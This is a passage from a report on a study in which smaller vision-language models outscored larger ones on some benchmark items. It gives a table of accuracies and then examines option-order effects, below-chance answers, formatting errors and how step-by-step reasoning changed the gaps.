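| Missing piece, 2 options | Molmo 2, 4B and 8B | 80.0%, 58.7% | 80.7%, 54.0% |
| Missing piece, 2 options | Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 80.7%, 60.7% | 76.0%, 70.0% |
| Camera movement, 2 options | Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | 51.9%, 24.1% | 49.6%, 28.6% |
| Real photograph, 4 options | InternVL3.5, 2B and 30B | 23.5%, 2.3% | 20.5%, 6.8% |

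Only the first two rows show a smaller model that could do the task. Molmo 2's decline is the most convincing, because it remains when the answer options are reversed and both sizes use the same type of image encoder. In Qwen3-VL, reversing the options cut the gap from 20 points to 6, so option order caused much of it.

In the last two rows, the smaller models were at chance and the larger ones far below it. The 32B Qwen model's answers about which way the camera had moved were wrong about three times in four, in either order. Reversing its answers would have scored over 70%, well above the 8B model. Its answers contained more information about the movement than the 8B model's, but with left and right swapped. This resembles the reversed rankings that arbitrary letters caused in Qwen3-4B, though a preference for one letter can't be the cause here.

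The 2.3% for InternVL3.5 30B is harder to interpret because the model may have consistently mistaken generated images for real ones, or its responses may have been unreadable. GPT-5.4 classified 1,300 wrong answers from across the study and found none that were right but in the wrong format. However, the sample excluded empty responses and stray characters, so the check can't show how many errors were of that kind.

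Finally, Saxena and colleagues asked both models in all 375 cases to reason step by step. The smaller model's typical lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, while the larger model led by that much in 101. Some of this change would have happened with any new prompt, because the researchers had selected the cases for their observed gap. But the smaller models also lost 3.9 points on average when they reasoned, while the larger ones gained 5.2. The smaller model kept its lead in 42% of the BLINK cases but in only 8% of those from the main set of university exam questions. Written reasoning may help more with a hard problem than with a misread image, but the researchers have not tested this.
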